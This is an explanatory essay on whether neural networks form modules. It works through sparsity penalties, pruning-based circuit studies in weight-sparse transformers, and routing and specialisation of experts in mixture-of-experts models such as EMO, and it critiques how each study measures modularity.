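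To see why changing goals might help, imagine a network that looks for a pattern in each half of an image. Its first task is to detect whether both halves contain the pattern, and its later task is to detect whether either half does. Only the last step needs to change if the network has a separate detector for each half, but much more of it may have to change if it mixes the two halves from the start. A penalty on connections works even when the goal stays the same. In the copying example, it would favour the version with four connections over the version with eight.

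### How a penalty removes connections

Evolution can use a count of connections directly, but the count changes only in jumps, so gradients can't pass through it, just as they can't pass through a sampled word. Engineers instead add a penalty to the training error based on the size of the weights. An L1 penalty is proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values, and an L2 penalty to the sum of their squares.

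Suppose training without a penalty would give a weight the value c, and moving it to w would raise the error by ½(w − c)². With a penalty of strength λ, training minimises one of these:

- L1: ½(w − c)² + λ|w|
- L2: ½(w − c)² + ½λw²

For a positive c, the L1 solution is c − λ, or zero if c is smaller than λ. The L2 solution is c/(1 + λ). With λ = 0.5, two weights change as follows:

| Weight without a penalty | With L1 | With L2 |
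|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.33 |

The L1 penalty pushes a positive weight down with a constant force of 0.5. At zero, the error pulls the first weight up with a force of only 0.3, so the weight stays at zero. The L2 penalty pushes with a force of 0.5w, which shrinks with the weight, so it never quite removes the connection.

In the copying example, the absolute weights add up to 4 when the network keeps the numbers separate and to about 5.7 when it mixes them, so an L1 penalty favours the separate, more modular version. The squared weights add up to 4 in both versions, so an L2 penalty is the same for both.

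An L1 penalty can favour sharing just as strongly. If two tasks need the same intermediate result and it takes 20 connections to compute, separate copies need 40 connections, while one shared copy needs 20 plus a few to deliver the result to both tasks. So we should expect sparse networks to separate computations that have little in common and to share the rest.

### Five rules in one network

Shi and colleagues tested this on a small network that learned five rules at once. The network received two seven-bit numbers, a and b, and had to return the last seven binary digits of a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b). It had three hidden layers of 300 neurons and 35 output neurons, seven for each rule. The design did not assign hidden neurons to particular rules.

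After training, the researchers set each of the network's 194,700 weights to zero in turn, measured how much each rule's output changed, and restored the weight. For each rule, they selected the quarter of the weights in each layer with the largest effects, leaving out any with practically no effect. Under a strong L1 penalty, most weights had so little effect that far fewer than a quarter qualified.

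They also gave each layer a specialisation score between 0 and 1, based on how the effect of each selected weight was divided among the rules. A weight scores 1 if it affects only one rule and 0 if it affects all five equally. A weight that affects two rules equally scores only 0.375. The layer's score is the average of these scores, with weights that have larger effects counting more.

Without an L1 penalty, the deepest of the three layers of hidden weights had a median score of 0.277 at the end of training. A weak penalty raised this to 0.481 and a strong one to 0.883. A weight would score about 0.88 if 95 per cent of its effect were on one rule and 5 per cent on another. Doubling the strong penalty did not raise the score further. The first layer remained only weakly specialised throughout, so the rules still shared much of their early processing.

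At the one penalty strength tested, L2 left much larger sets of weights than L1, preserved the rules less well and produced lower scores in the deeper layers. We would expect this, because L2 shrinks weights whereas L1 removes them.

Shi and colleagues then set all the weights to zero except those selected for one rule. The remaining network kept much of its accuracy on that rule and was less accurate on the other four. They found the same pattern with logical rules, with pictures of digits as inputs, and in a very small transformer.

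### How much do the separate outputs explain?

The retention test is weaker than it looks because each rule had its own output neurons. A weight leading into the multiplication outputs can't affect the answer for addition, so the researchers' selection method never includes it in the addition set. When they keep only the addition weights, the outputs for the other four rules receive only fixed biases and give the same answer for every input. Accuracy on those rules would therefore fall even if all five rules shared every hidden neuron.

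The remaining accuracy on the other rules is equally uninformative, because the researchers scored each binary digit separately. A constant answer gets roughly half the digits right, and sometimes more. For example, the second-to-last binary digit of a square number is always 0. The test shows that the selected weights are enough to compute their own rule, but not that the hidden layers process the rules separately.

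The specialisation score is better evidence, since it leaves out the output weights. The networks with and without a penalty had the same separate outputs, so the outputs alone can't explain the rise from 0.277 to 0.883. But the separate outputs may have helped the penalty produce that rise. Suppose a neuron in the last hidden layer feeds the outputs of all five rules, and the penalty removes its connections to four of them. Every weight leading into that neuron then affects only one rule, so its score rises to 1. This specialisation is real, but it depends partly on the designers having given each rule a separate output.

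This would also help explain why specialisation was strongest in the deepest layer. Another reason, Shi and colleagues suggest, is that successive layers produce features whose contributions are easier to separate with a sparse penalty. They support this with a mathematical argument about a simplified linear model, but acknowledge that the argument isn't a theory of how the real network trains. They also list the separate outputs among their study's limitations.

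Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by giving all five rules the same seven output neurons and adding an input that identifies the rule. They could also remove one rule's selected weights from the hidden layers only and test the other four rules. Shi and colleagues always kept the selected weights and removed the rest, which tests whether a part can work alone but not whether the others can work without it.

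In a further experiment, the rules affected one another during training. When the researchers gave errors on ab or a(a + b) five times as much weight as errors on the other rules, average accuracy improved on all five. Giving a² or b² the extra weight improved accuracy on that rule but reduced it on the others on average.

### Recombining the parts

Shi and colleagues also tested whether the selected parts could work together in new arrangements without retraining any weights. In one arrangement, they used the addition part to compute a + b, converted the output to clean zeros and ones, and fed it with a into the multiplication part to get a(a + b). In the other, they computed a² and ab and then added them. With strong penalties, both arrangements matched or exceeded the full network's accuracy on a(a + b).

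This shows that each part computes a usable function on inputs from another part. It is weaker evidence about how the network is organised, because the researchers ran each part as a separate copy of the masked network, so two parts could share many weights without interfering. They also passed the results between parts themselves. One could run the full network twice in the same way, reading the sum from its addition outputs and entering it as a new input, even if it had no modules.

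Training with a penalty made the networks' parts much smaller, but recombination also worked in networks trained without one.

### Charging for long connections

A penalty can also depend on a connection's length. In their grid-navigation study, Soligo and colleagues gave each neuron a position in a plane and penalised connections between distant neurons more heavily. They used a logarithmic penalty, which favours a few large weights over many small ones. Under L1, two weights of 1 incur the same penalty as one weight of 2. With log(1 + |w|), for example, the total penalty is 1.39 for the two smaller weights and 1.10 for the larger one.

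During training, the researchers periodically swapped the positions of neurons when doing so lowered the penalty on long connections. A swap doesn't change what the network computes, but it brings strongly connected neurons closer together. Training then gradually removed many of the long connections between groups. When the researchers left out either the swaps or the distance penalty, the networks were less modular.

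Soligo and colleagues found the modules by grouping neurons twice, first by the strength of their connections and then by how closely their activity was correlated. They merged neighbouring groups when this made the modules more isolated or made the two groupings agree more closely.

They then disabled individual modules by setting all their parameters to a large negative number. In one network for a three-dimensional grid, disabling a module cut forward and backward moves by 83 per cent. In a flat grid where the agent had to reach one of two keys, it cut up and down moves by 95 per cent. A less heavily penalised network was less cleanly divided. Disabling one of its modules cut vertical moves by 91 per cent, but disabling the other cut horizontal moves by only 42 per cent.

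This experiment tests what the network can still do without one of its modules, unlike the retention test on arithmetic rules. In the grids with moving obstacles, disabling a module made the agent succeed less often, but its actions didn't lead to failure more often. The remaining modules could evidently still choose reasonable moves along their own axes. Here too, though, the output design encouraged the division into modules, because each direction of movement had its own output neuron.

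The structure of the task limited how far the networks could divide into independent modules. In the key-finding networks, both modules continued to read the input that identified the correct key, however strong the penalty, because neither could steer towards the right key without it. In the obstacle grids, the modules became completely independent under strong penalties, but the networks relied more on the goal's position and less on the obstacles. One possible reason is that an obstacle to the right blocks the agent only if it is in the same row. The module that controls horizontal moves therefore needs vertical coordinates to avoid the obstacle, but the penalty discourages connections between the two.

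At the point where modules emerged, success fell by about 12 per cent in the obstacle grids and 0.8 per cent in the key-finding task. The modular networks had at least roughly 90 per cent fewer parameters. A network trained with the same penalty to play the simple video game Pong formed a single sparse module, which suggests that sparsity doesn't create divisions where the task has none.

### Language models with most weights removed

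Gao and colleagues trained transformers to predict Python code under a stricter form of weight sparsity. After every training step, they kept only a set number of the largest weights in each matrix and changed the rest to zero. Unlike an L1 penalty, this doesn't shrink the weights that remain. They started with dense matrices and gradually lowered the number of weights they kept, usually over the first half of training.

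They then looked for the circuits behind 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they learned a mask over the model's nodes, which were individual neurons, attention channels, and points where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. They trained the mask to remove as many nodes as possible while keeping the task error low, usually at 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86 per cent for the correct continuation.

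The circuits in the weight-sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in dense models with similar overall prediction error. Ablation tests showed that the circuits were sufficient and necessary for their tasks.

The quotation-mark circuit is small enough to describe completely. One neuron in the first feedforward layer responds to any opening quotation mark, and a second distinguishes single marks from double ones. An attention head then uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where that signal determines the closing mark.

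The researchers used a circuit for closing lists to predict the model's mistakes. The model determines whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Two such signals among 10 tokens average 0.2, but among 100 tokens they average only 0.02. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would get the nesting wrong in long lists, and it did, even with none of its nodes removed. An unmatched bracket in a comment also caused errors. These tests are valuable because they check the explanation against the whole model's behaviour on new inputs.

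The bracket error also appeared in dense models of similar ability, which suggests that they may use a similar method. Gao and colleagues tested this more directly by training a weight-sparse model alongside a dense one, with bridges that translate between the two models' internal states. They started runs in one model, crossed a bridge at some layer and finished in the other. They trained the sparse model and the bridges so that these mixed runs gave the dense model's predictions.

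The bridges let the researchers change a single understandable signal in the sparse model and translate the change into the dense one. When they switched the signal for the type of quotation mark from double to single, the dense model became much more likely to produce a single mark. Changing a second signal, for whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. The results are preliminary and come from two tasks in four-layer models, but sparse models may offer a way to study ordinary ones.

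Gao and colleagues estimate that their weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. They don't expect such models ever to approach the efficiency of dense ones. At a fixed total size, removing more weights produced smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved both, but they had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The forum post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* describes the training method as a drawback worth accepting because it makes the circuits so clean.

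### When a small circuit misdescribes the model

A search over many masks may find a small circuit that performs a task but doesn't reflect how the full model performs it. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) tested this by training similar sparse models on simple stories. The finding that sparse models have smaller circuits than dense ones mostly replicated. It held on two tasks that involved pronouns. On a third, choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model, and the difference was smaller.

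Drori then used the pruning procedure to find a circuit for a meaningless task, in which the next word should be "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The resulting circuit had about 30 nodes and was more than 95 per cent accurate. The ordinary task of choosing "he" or "she" needed only about 10 nodes, so the meaningless task was harder, but the procedure still found a circuit for a task that training gave the model no reason to learn.

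Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", where the correct pronoun matches the first name. The two people in the pruning examples always had different genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that did not match the second name. The full model couldn't have relied on this shortcut, because it was right 81 per cent of the time when both people had the same gender. Yet many of the 77 successful pruning runs found circuits that were almost always wrong on same-gender sentences.

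Some nodes also changed roles after pruning. One node acted as a question detector in the pruned model, but in the full model its activity at the end of a sentence didn't indicate whether the sentence was a question.

Drori removed nodes by setting them to zero, because this gave smaller circuits than Gao and colleagues' method of freezing them at their average values. Drori acknowledges that using averages might have given more faithful circuits, but says it required about 100 nodes for the simple pronoun task. Drori also presents the results as a problem with the pruning procedure, not with weight-sparse training. Drori's results don't overturn the bracket results, which Gao and colleagues checked in the unpruned model.

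### What single weights do across all text

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) started with individual weights, rather than with a chosen task as in pruning, and looked for when each one matters. They removed a weight, found the places in a body of text where the model's predictions changed most, and asked a language model to write short rules describing those places. One rule was that the current word is "import" or "from".

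They tested each rule in two ways. First they kept the weight only where the rule applied, which should recover most of the performance lost by removing it everywhere. Then they kept it only where the rule did not apply, which should recover very little. Suppose removing the weight everywhere raises the prediction error by 0.0010. If keeping it only where the rule applies reduces the increase to 0.0001, the recovery is 90 per cent. If keeping it only in the rest of the text leaves an increase of 0.0009, the recovery is 10 per cent. This rule would pass, since the researchers required at least 75 per cent recovery in the first test and at most 25 per cent in the second. They also rejected any rule that applied to more than half the text.

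Because a language model can find patterns that happen to fit one sample, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim retested every rule on new text. Their strictest measure required a weight to pass reliably across ten further samples. The shares of nonzero weights that passed, in per cent, were:

| Model | Original text | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
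| Drori's sparse model | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

Drori's two models give the most informative comparison because they have the same architecture and learned from the same stories. The sparse model's rate was less than twice the dense model's on the original text, but more than six times as high under the strictest test. The paper's abstract reports 12 to 31 per cent for sparse models, higher than the 9.6 and 15.0 per cent that passed the strictest test.

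Gao and colleagues' circuit tests showed that certain nodes matter for a task, but not that they matter little elsewhere. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim did check this for individual weights. Their rules describe when a weight matters but not what it contributes. Nearly all the rules concerned the current word or its immediate neighbours, and the method would miss a weight whose role depended on the meaning of a passage. Even in the sparse models, most of the nonzero weights failed the strictest test.

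A weight with a narrow role is still much smaller than a module. In one case, the researchers could separately describe each of the nine incoming weights of a neuron that responded to numbers. Some mattered for one-digit numbers, others for two- or three-digit numbers. This shows how one neuron divides its inputs, but gives little evidence about whether the model has a separate part for arithmetic.

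### Why a compact circuit need not be a module

Models without sparse weights can also have small circuits. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues) reports that circuits built from a language model's feedforward neurons are as sparse as those built from sparse autoencoder features. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that re-expresses a model's activations as a small number of active features. If ordinary neurons can also give compact circuits, finding a compact circuit is weak evidence about how the model's weights are organised.

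A circuit's size also doesn't show whether other tasks depend on the same nodes. For example, two networks might each perform three tasks, with a ten-node circuit for each task. In the first network, the circuits share no nodes. In the second, they share eight. All six circuits are compact, sufficient and necessary for their own tasks, but only the first network has a separate module for each task. Removing one of its circuits would leave the other two tasks intact, while removing a circuit from the second network would probably damage all three.

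Gao and colleagues' models appear to lie somewhere between these cases. Four components carry out the main steps of the quotation-mark circuit, and 41 connections link them to the rest of the network, though the task uses only nine of these. In the bracket circuit, 283 connections link six channels to the rest of the network. Some of these connections may have little effect. But Gao and colleagues also report that concepts in more complex tasks are often spread across nodes that serve other tasks, although less so than in dense models.

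With 20 tasks and a circuit for each, researchers could measure independence directly by removing each circuit in turn and testing the model on every task, which would give a table of 400 results. If the circuits are modules, the large losses should lie on the diagonal, where each task is tested without its own circuit. Each pair of tasks would then be a test for double dissociation. The ablation test that Gao and colleagues describe covers only the diagonal. Large losses elsewhere would show which tasks depend on the same parts, and could rule out separate modules.

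Testing for reuse needs a different experiment, because two independent modules can do the same thing, like the duplicate adders that Csordás and colleagues found. An L1 penalty might prevent such duplication, since one adder needs fewer weights than two. However, the network would also need weights to route the second pair of numbers into the shared adder and their sum out of it. If these weights added more to the penalty than a second adder would, the penalty would favour duplication. Training the same networks with penalties of different strengths would show which effect is stronger. If a single adder did emerge, removing it should ruin both sums, so a network that reused its adder would fail a test that looked only for independence between the two tasks.

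## Do the experts in a mixture-of-experts model become modules?

Weight sparsity permanently removes most of a network's connections. A mixture-of-experts model keeps nearly all of them but runs only a few of its sub-networks, called experts, for each token. Engineers adopted this design mainly because it reduces the computation needed to run large models. Training rewards experts for improving predictions, not for keeping to one subject, so an expert need not specialize in a field such as chemistry or law, despite its name.

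### How a router learns from a discrete choice

In a transformer, experts usually replace the feedforward part of a layer. Each expert is a small feedforward network, and all tokens still share the attention heads. In the standard design, which Wang, Bhagia and Min set out in *EMO* (2026), the router reads a token's internal state x and gives each expert a score rᵢ. It then turns the scores into probabilities:

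pᵢ = exp(rᵢ) / Σ exp(rⱼ)

where the sum runs over all the experts. The layer runs only the k experts with the highest probabilities. If Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, the layer's output is

y = Σ pᵢ Eᵢ(x)

where the sum runs over the chosen experts. Some models also have shared experts, which run for every token.

Choosing the top k is a discrete step, like sampling a word, so no gradient passes through the choice itself. But the layer also multiplies each chosen expert's output by pᵢ, which changes smoothly with the scores, and the gradient reaches the router through this multiplication. If one expert i runs, and g is the rate at which the error L changes with pᵢ, then

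- ∂L/∂rᵢ = g pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)
- ∂L/∂rⱼ = −g pᵢ pⱼ for every other expert j

Suppose four experts have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, and only the first one runs. If g = −2, giving expert 1 more weight would reduce the error. The derivatives for the four scores are −0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, so a training step raises the score of expert 1 and lowers the other three. Expert 2's score falls even though expert 2 never ran and might have done better. The router is trained on whether the chosen expert was useful, without comparing it to the others.

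If the layer always gave its single chosen expert a weight of 1, the router would get no gradient from the prediction error.

### Why load balancing spreads tokens

Training only the chosen experts can make a small early advantage grow. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (Rossigneux and Haroun, 2026) describes a cycle in which a part of the network that responds slightly more strongly receives more examples, so it gets more training and becomes more dominant. Eventually most of the other parts may do nothing.

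Engineers prevent this collapse by adding a load-balancing penalty to the training error. For n experts, it is proportional to

B = n Σ fᵢPᵢ

where fᵢ is the fraction of tokens that go to expert i and Pᵢ is that expert's average probability. With four equally used experts, B = 4 × 4 × (0.25 × 0.25) = 1. If every token goes to the first expert and the average probabilities are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, B rises to 2.8. The fractions are counts, so they provide no gradient. The penalty acts through the probabilities, and it pushes hardest against the busiest expert because the derivative of B with respect to Pᵢ is nfᵢ.

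The penalty doesn't depend on what the tokens mean. Sending all the chemistry to one expert and an equal amount of law to another incurs the same penalty as splitting both subjects evenly between them. Load balancing therefore spreads work across all the experts but doesn't favour dividing the tokens by subject. However, *Extracting Small Translation Specialists from LLMs by Aggressively Pruning Experts* (2026) cites evidence that the degree of specialisation depends on how engineers balance the load.

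### An earlier test with known rules

Nobody knows the best way to divide work among a language model's experts, so it is hard to tell whether they have divided it well. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie, in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* (2022), avoided this problem by inventing tasks with known rules. In the simplest task, a network received two numbers and the index of a rule, and each rule required a different weighted sum of the numbers. The tasks had between 2 and 32 rules, and each modular network had as many modules as rules.

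They trained about 20,000 models, using feedforward, attention-based and recurrent networks, and compared four designs. The percentages show how often each design performed best:

| Design | How it combines modules | Share of wins |
|---|---|---|
| Monolithic | One network does everything | 10.8 |
| Modular | Weights depend on the whole input | 7.3 |
| Modular, guided | Weights depend only on the rule's index | 20.5 |
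| Modular, assigned | Researchers give each module one rule | 61.4 |

When Mittal and colleagues compared only the monolithic and modular networks, the modular network won 59.6 per cent of the time. It had fewer outright wins when all the designs were compared, because one of the other designs usually did better than both.

With enough capacity, the ordinary modular network could represent any solution that the assigned version could, so it did worse because training failed to find a good division of labour. Suppose four rules are equally common, and the four modules do 25, 25, 0 and 50 per cent of the work. One module is idle, and another has to handle two rules. Mittal and colleagues found that such collapse became worse as they added rules, although specialisation also helped most on tasks with many rules.

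Good specialisation would improve performance, but it can't explain much of the trained modular networks' modest advantage, because they specialised poorly. Their design may have been easier to train. Modern language models could do better, because Mittal and colleagues used no load balancing, though they suggested it as a remedy, and their networks blended the outputs of all the modules instead of running a chosen few.

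### Punctuation, subjects or small tasks?

Researchers disagree about what experts in language models learn. Some report that routing mostly follows surface patterns, so that one expert receives prepositions and another receives punctuation. Others report experts that specialize in broad subjects such as biology. The evidence is ambiguous enough that two of the 2026 papers cite the same study of OLMoE, an open mixture-of-experts model, in support of opposite conclusions.

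Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, argue for a third answer, that experts do narrow tasks, each of which may fall within one subject but covers only a small part of it. They first trained probes to detect 58 concepts, including parts of speech and features of program code, from between 1 and 64 neurons in 12 models, some dense and some with experts. Probes that read a single neuron usually did better in an expert than in a dense layer, and the advantage was greatest in the models that ran the smallest fraction of their experts. Probes did better in OLMoE, which has 1 billion active parameters, than in a dense model from the same family with seven times as many.

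This comparison may favour experts. Herbst and colleagues tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it, and kept the result from the best expert. If 90 per cent of an expert's tokens come from LaTeX, a typesetting language, a probe that predicts "LaTeX" for every token has an F1 score of 0.95. (F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of true cases found.) On evenly split examples, the same probe would score 0.67. Unless Herbst and colleagues rebalanced the examples after the router's filtering, some of the neurons' apparent clarity may come from the router.

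They then described whole experts. For each one, they found the 20 passages in which it changed the residual stream most and asked a language model to describe in a sentence what the expert does. They tested the description in a second model call, which asked the model to use it to tell passages where the expert was active from passages where other experts were. Most descriptions had F1 scores above 0.8. For example, one OLMoE expert promotes closing brackets in LaTeX, and an expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B completes the names of Iranian provinces, counties and districts.

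Herbst and colleagues also tested these descriptions on 30 OLMoE experts by writing new sentences. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", for example, an expert for idioms should become active at the last "the" and promote "room". They measured how much each expert in a layer directly raised the target word's score, and the expected expert was usually among the top eight. On sentences written for other experts, it was inactive 80 per cent of the time.

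Both figures are weaker evidence than they look. OLMoE runs 8 of its 64 experts for each token, so an expert picked at random would be idle for 87.5 per cent of tokens. An expert that runs and makes any positive contribution is also very likely to be among the top eight. The results are still useful because the router consistently chose the expected expert for matching sentences, which means that the descriptions predict routing on new text. Herbst and colleagues call the test causal, but they measured contributions during normal runs and did not remove the experts, so the test can't show whether the model could have completed the idiom without them.

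Herbst and colleagues also grouped the vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters and compared the words that each expert promotes with the average for its layer. In late layers, experts looked far more specialised with 5,000 clusters than with 10, which the researchers take as evidence that experts perform narrow tasks. But finer clusters tend to give higher scores anyway, because splitting a cluster can reveal differences within it. An expert that promotes biology words in general, but some more than others, would also look more specialised with more clusters.

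*RouterInterp* (2026) proposes that one expert can have many unrelated narrow specialities. For example, an expert might handle closing brackets, the names of medicines and some kinds of legal citation, but not the rest of programming, medicine or law. The paper describes each expert in gpt-oss-20b using the sparse-autoencoder features that best predicted when the router chose it. This method had 57 per cent higher detection accuracy than earlier methods based on token statistics.

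This account is compatible with most of Herbst and colleagues' results. An expert's 20 strongest passages might all involve one speciality, so its description would be accurate for those passages but omit its other work. The strict test that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim used for single weights would help here. Applied to experts, it would mean keeping an expert only where its description applies and measuring how much of its contribution remains.

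Toy models suggest how a router can learn to match experts to the features they represent. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) trained networks with 10 experts to represent 100 features. Experts that represented more features cleanly ran less often on arbitrary inputs but, with one exception, much more often when their own features were present. However, a feature in a toy model is far simpler than a subject such as chemistry.

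More specialisation doesn't necessarily make a better model either. *Investigating Expert Semantic Specialization in Mixture-of-Expert Models* (2026) introduces a Semantic Specialization Index, which uses sparse-autoencoder features to measure how far experts divide their work by meaning. Specialisation did not rise steadily during training or keep increasing as the model improved. The paper suggests that there may be a best level of specialisation. Establishing that would require varying specialisation while holding other conditions fixed, since many other things also change as a model trains.

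### Experts that work on the same questions

A group of experts might cover a subject together even if no single expert covers it. In *Specialization through Collaboration*, Tang, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked for such groups using 2,812 exam questions in mathematics, computer science, physics, law and psychology. For each question, they added up the routing weights that each expert in each layer received. They then used dictionary learning to describe each question as a combination of a few recurring patterns, where each pattern is a group of experts that tend to be active on the same questions.

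The groups concentrated on single subjects more than individual experts did. The model used similar experts for mathematics, physics and computer science, but less similar ones for mathematics and law. Some patterns also contained narrower ones. For example, a broad pattern for dates, symbols and calculation contained a separate pattern for calculation.

Tang and colleagues call this collaboration, but their method measures only whether experts are active on the same question. If one expert runs on the numbers in physics problems and another on the units, adding up the weights over a whole question would put both in one group, even if neither expert's output affected the other's. To show that two experts work together, researchers would need to change one expert's output and see whether the other's contribution changes.

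Tang and colleagues also used the groups to decide which experts to delete. They removed up to half of the experts in some configurations with little loss of performance, and report results 2.5 per cent better on average than those of existing methods. This shows that the patterns help identify dispensable experts, but not that the remaining groups are modules, because a group could have been kept because it is essential to every subject.

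### Training experts to work in groups

Wang and colleagues changed the training to make groups of experts usable on their own. They reasoned that the tokens in one document usually concern the same subject, so their method, EMO, makes all the tokens in a document choose from a shared pool of experts. The documents have no subject labels.

The router first computes its usual probabilities for every token in the document and averages them. The d experts with the highest averages form the pool. The router then sets the probabilities of all other experts to zero, rescales the remaining ones to sum to 1, and chooses the top k experts for each token.

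Suppose a document has two tokens, the layer has four experts, each token uses one expert and the pool holds two:

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Second token | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

Experts 1 and 2 have the highest average probabilities, so they form the pool. After rescaling, their probabilities for the first token are 0.625 and 0.375, so it goes to expert 1, as it would in a standard model. For the second token they are 0.25 and 0.75, so it goes to expert 2, whereas a standard model would send it to expert 4. Expert 2 is in the pool because its probability is fairly high for both tokens, although it isn't the highest for either.

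The pool also changes what the router learns. When the second token affects the prediction error, the gradient can adjust the scores of experts 1 and 2, but not those of experts 3 and 4, because the rescaled probabilities no longer depend on them. The load-balancing penalty can still change those scores, so the excluded experts may enter later pools.

That penalty would normally work against the pools. To save communication between processors, training programs often compute it on a small batch of only a few documents. Suppose a batch has one chemistry document, whose tokens are split equally between experts 1 and 2. If each has an average probability of one half, B = 4 × (0.25 + 0.25) = 2, so the penalty pushes the chemistry tokens towards experts 3 and 4. If the program also counts a law document of the same length that uses experts 3 and 4 equally, all four experts are used equally and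 B = 1. Wang and colleagues therefore counted expert use across many documents, which also made training more stable in their experiments.

They also varied the size of the pool. A model that always trained with a pool of 32 experts scored 36.6 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, when tested with 32 experts, but 33.6 per cent when tested with all of them. Choosing the pool size at random for each document, from the number of active experts up to the full set, raised these scores to 37.0 and 38.1 per cent. It also raised the score with eight experts from 29.6 to 33.7 per cent.

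### What the groups can do alone

Wang and colleagues trained an EMO model and a standard model with the same architecture on 1 trillion tokens. Each had 14 billion parameters, of which about 1 billion were active for any token, and used 8 of its 128 experts at a time. With all experts available, the scores in per cent were:

| Test | Standard model | EMO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests | 63.9 | 63.1 |
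| Five tests with written answers | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| MMLU | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version) | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 13.9 | 12.0 |

The EMO paper's conclusion that EMO matches the standard model is a little generous. EMO scored lower on four of the five measures, and on the same four when both kinds of model were trained on 130 billion tokens. The differences are small, but modularity may have made the model slightly worse.

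They then chose a separate group of experts for each subject, using a small set of example questions to see which experts the router preferred. They deleted the other experts and tested the reduced model on that subject. On the subject tests in MMLU and MMLU-Pro, EMO lost about 1 percentage point with 25 per cent of its experts and 3 points with 12.5 per cent. The standard model lost about 10 and 15 points. EMO's scores in per cent without further training were:

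| Experts kept | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 42.8 | 12.0 |
| 64 | 42.5 | 11.0 |
| 32 | 41.4 | 11.7 |
| 16 | 39.9 | 12.2 |
| 8 | 36.1 | 6.9 |

The standard model with eight experts repeated "2005" when asked how much longer Harry slept than James, while EMO, also with eight experts, calculated the right answer.

As a control, Wang and colleagues kept a random group of experts. Performance quickly fell to the level of guessing as they made the group smaller, so the EMO model had not simply become robust to losing any experts. A single question with a few worked examples in its prompt was enough to choose the experts well.

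The averages leave out a catch-all category called "other", on the grounds that it doesn't represent a specific subject. In the shorter training runs, EMO groups of 8 and 32 experts did worse on this category than small models trained from scratch, but matched or beat them on the specific subjects. The exclusion makes EMO's average look better. But we would also expect this weakness if each group covers a limited range of subjects.

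EMO's routing patterns also followed subjects. When Wang and colleagues grouped tokens by their routing probabilities, EMO's clusters included health, news reporting and American politics, while the standard model's included prepositions and definite articles. Some of this follows from the training rule, which keeps each document's tokens within one pool of experts. But the rule doesn't require two different health articles to use similar pools. Wang and colleagues compared expert use across 20 million documents in 24 subject categories and found that documents on the same subject tend to use similar pools. The differences between subjects were clearest in the later layers.

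Engineers may be able to add some of this organisation late in training. Wang and colleagues took a standard model already trained on 1 trillion tokens and trained it on another 50 billion with document pools. With 16 experts, it scored 35.4 per cent on MMLU, compared with 39.9 per cent for the model trained with pools from the start.

### Assigning subjects, or making parts compete

Engineers can also decide in advance what each expert specialises in. In BTX and FlexOlmo, two earlier methods, they divide the training data by subject, train separate experts on each part and merge them into one mixture-of-experts model. These experts specialise because each has seen different data, much as agents in a pipeline have different roles because an engineer assigned them. The approach requires subject labels for the training data. As Ai2 explains in its announcement of *EMO* (2026), it is also unclear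 which experts should handle a subject not on the original list.

EMO trains all the experts together and lets the groups form during training, so it doesn't need a list of subjects. Wang and colleagues argue that fixed subjects also limit a model's overall performance, but their experiments don't compare EMO directly with BTX or FlexOlmo.

Rossigneux and Haroun get parts of a network to specialise without subject labels or a separate router. They worked with small image classifiers, and in their main experiments they divided a hidden layer of 512 neurons into four groups. For each image, only the most active group stays on. One term added to the training error encourages a clear winner for each image, and another encourages the network to use all the groups equally over a batch. The groups therefore compete for images, but neither term uses class labels.

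On a set of 100 image classes, the network with four competing groups had an accuracy of 57.8 per cent, compared with 58.8 per cent for an ordinary network. The winning group gave 0.65 nats of information about an image's class, out of a possible 1.39, compared with 0.04 in the ordinary network. (A nat is about 1.44 bits.) Related classes, such as different kinds of dog, shared a group about three times as often as they would by chance. A version with a learned router did about as well with four groups, but with 16 groups its accuracy was 51.0 per cent, compared with 56.8 per cent for the competing groups.

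Rossigneux and Haroun also removed each group and tested the network, which the EMO and OLMoE studies did not do. They assigned each class to the group that won most often on its images, then compared the loss of accuracy on a group's own classes with the loss on all the others. The average losses, in percentage points, were:

| Network and layer | Own classes | Other classes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
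| Competing groups, second layer | 22.4 | 11.4 | 11.0 |
| Ordinary network, second layer | 32.2 | 21.6 | 10.6 |
| Competing groups, third layer | 27.3 | 9.2 | 18.1 |
| Ordinary network, third layer | 19.9 | 13.1 | 6.8 |

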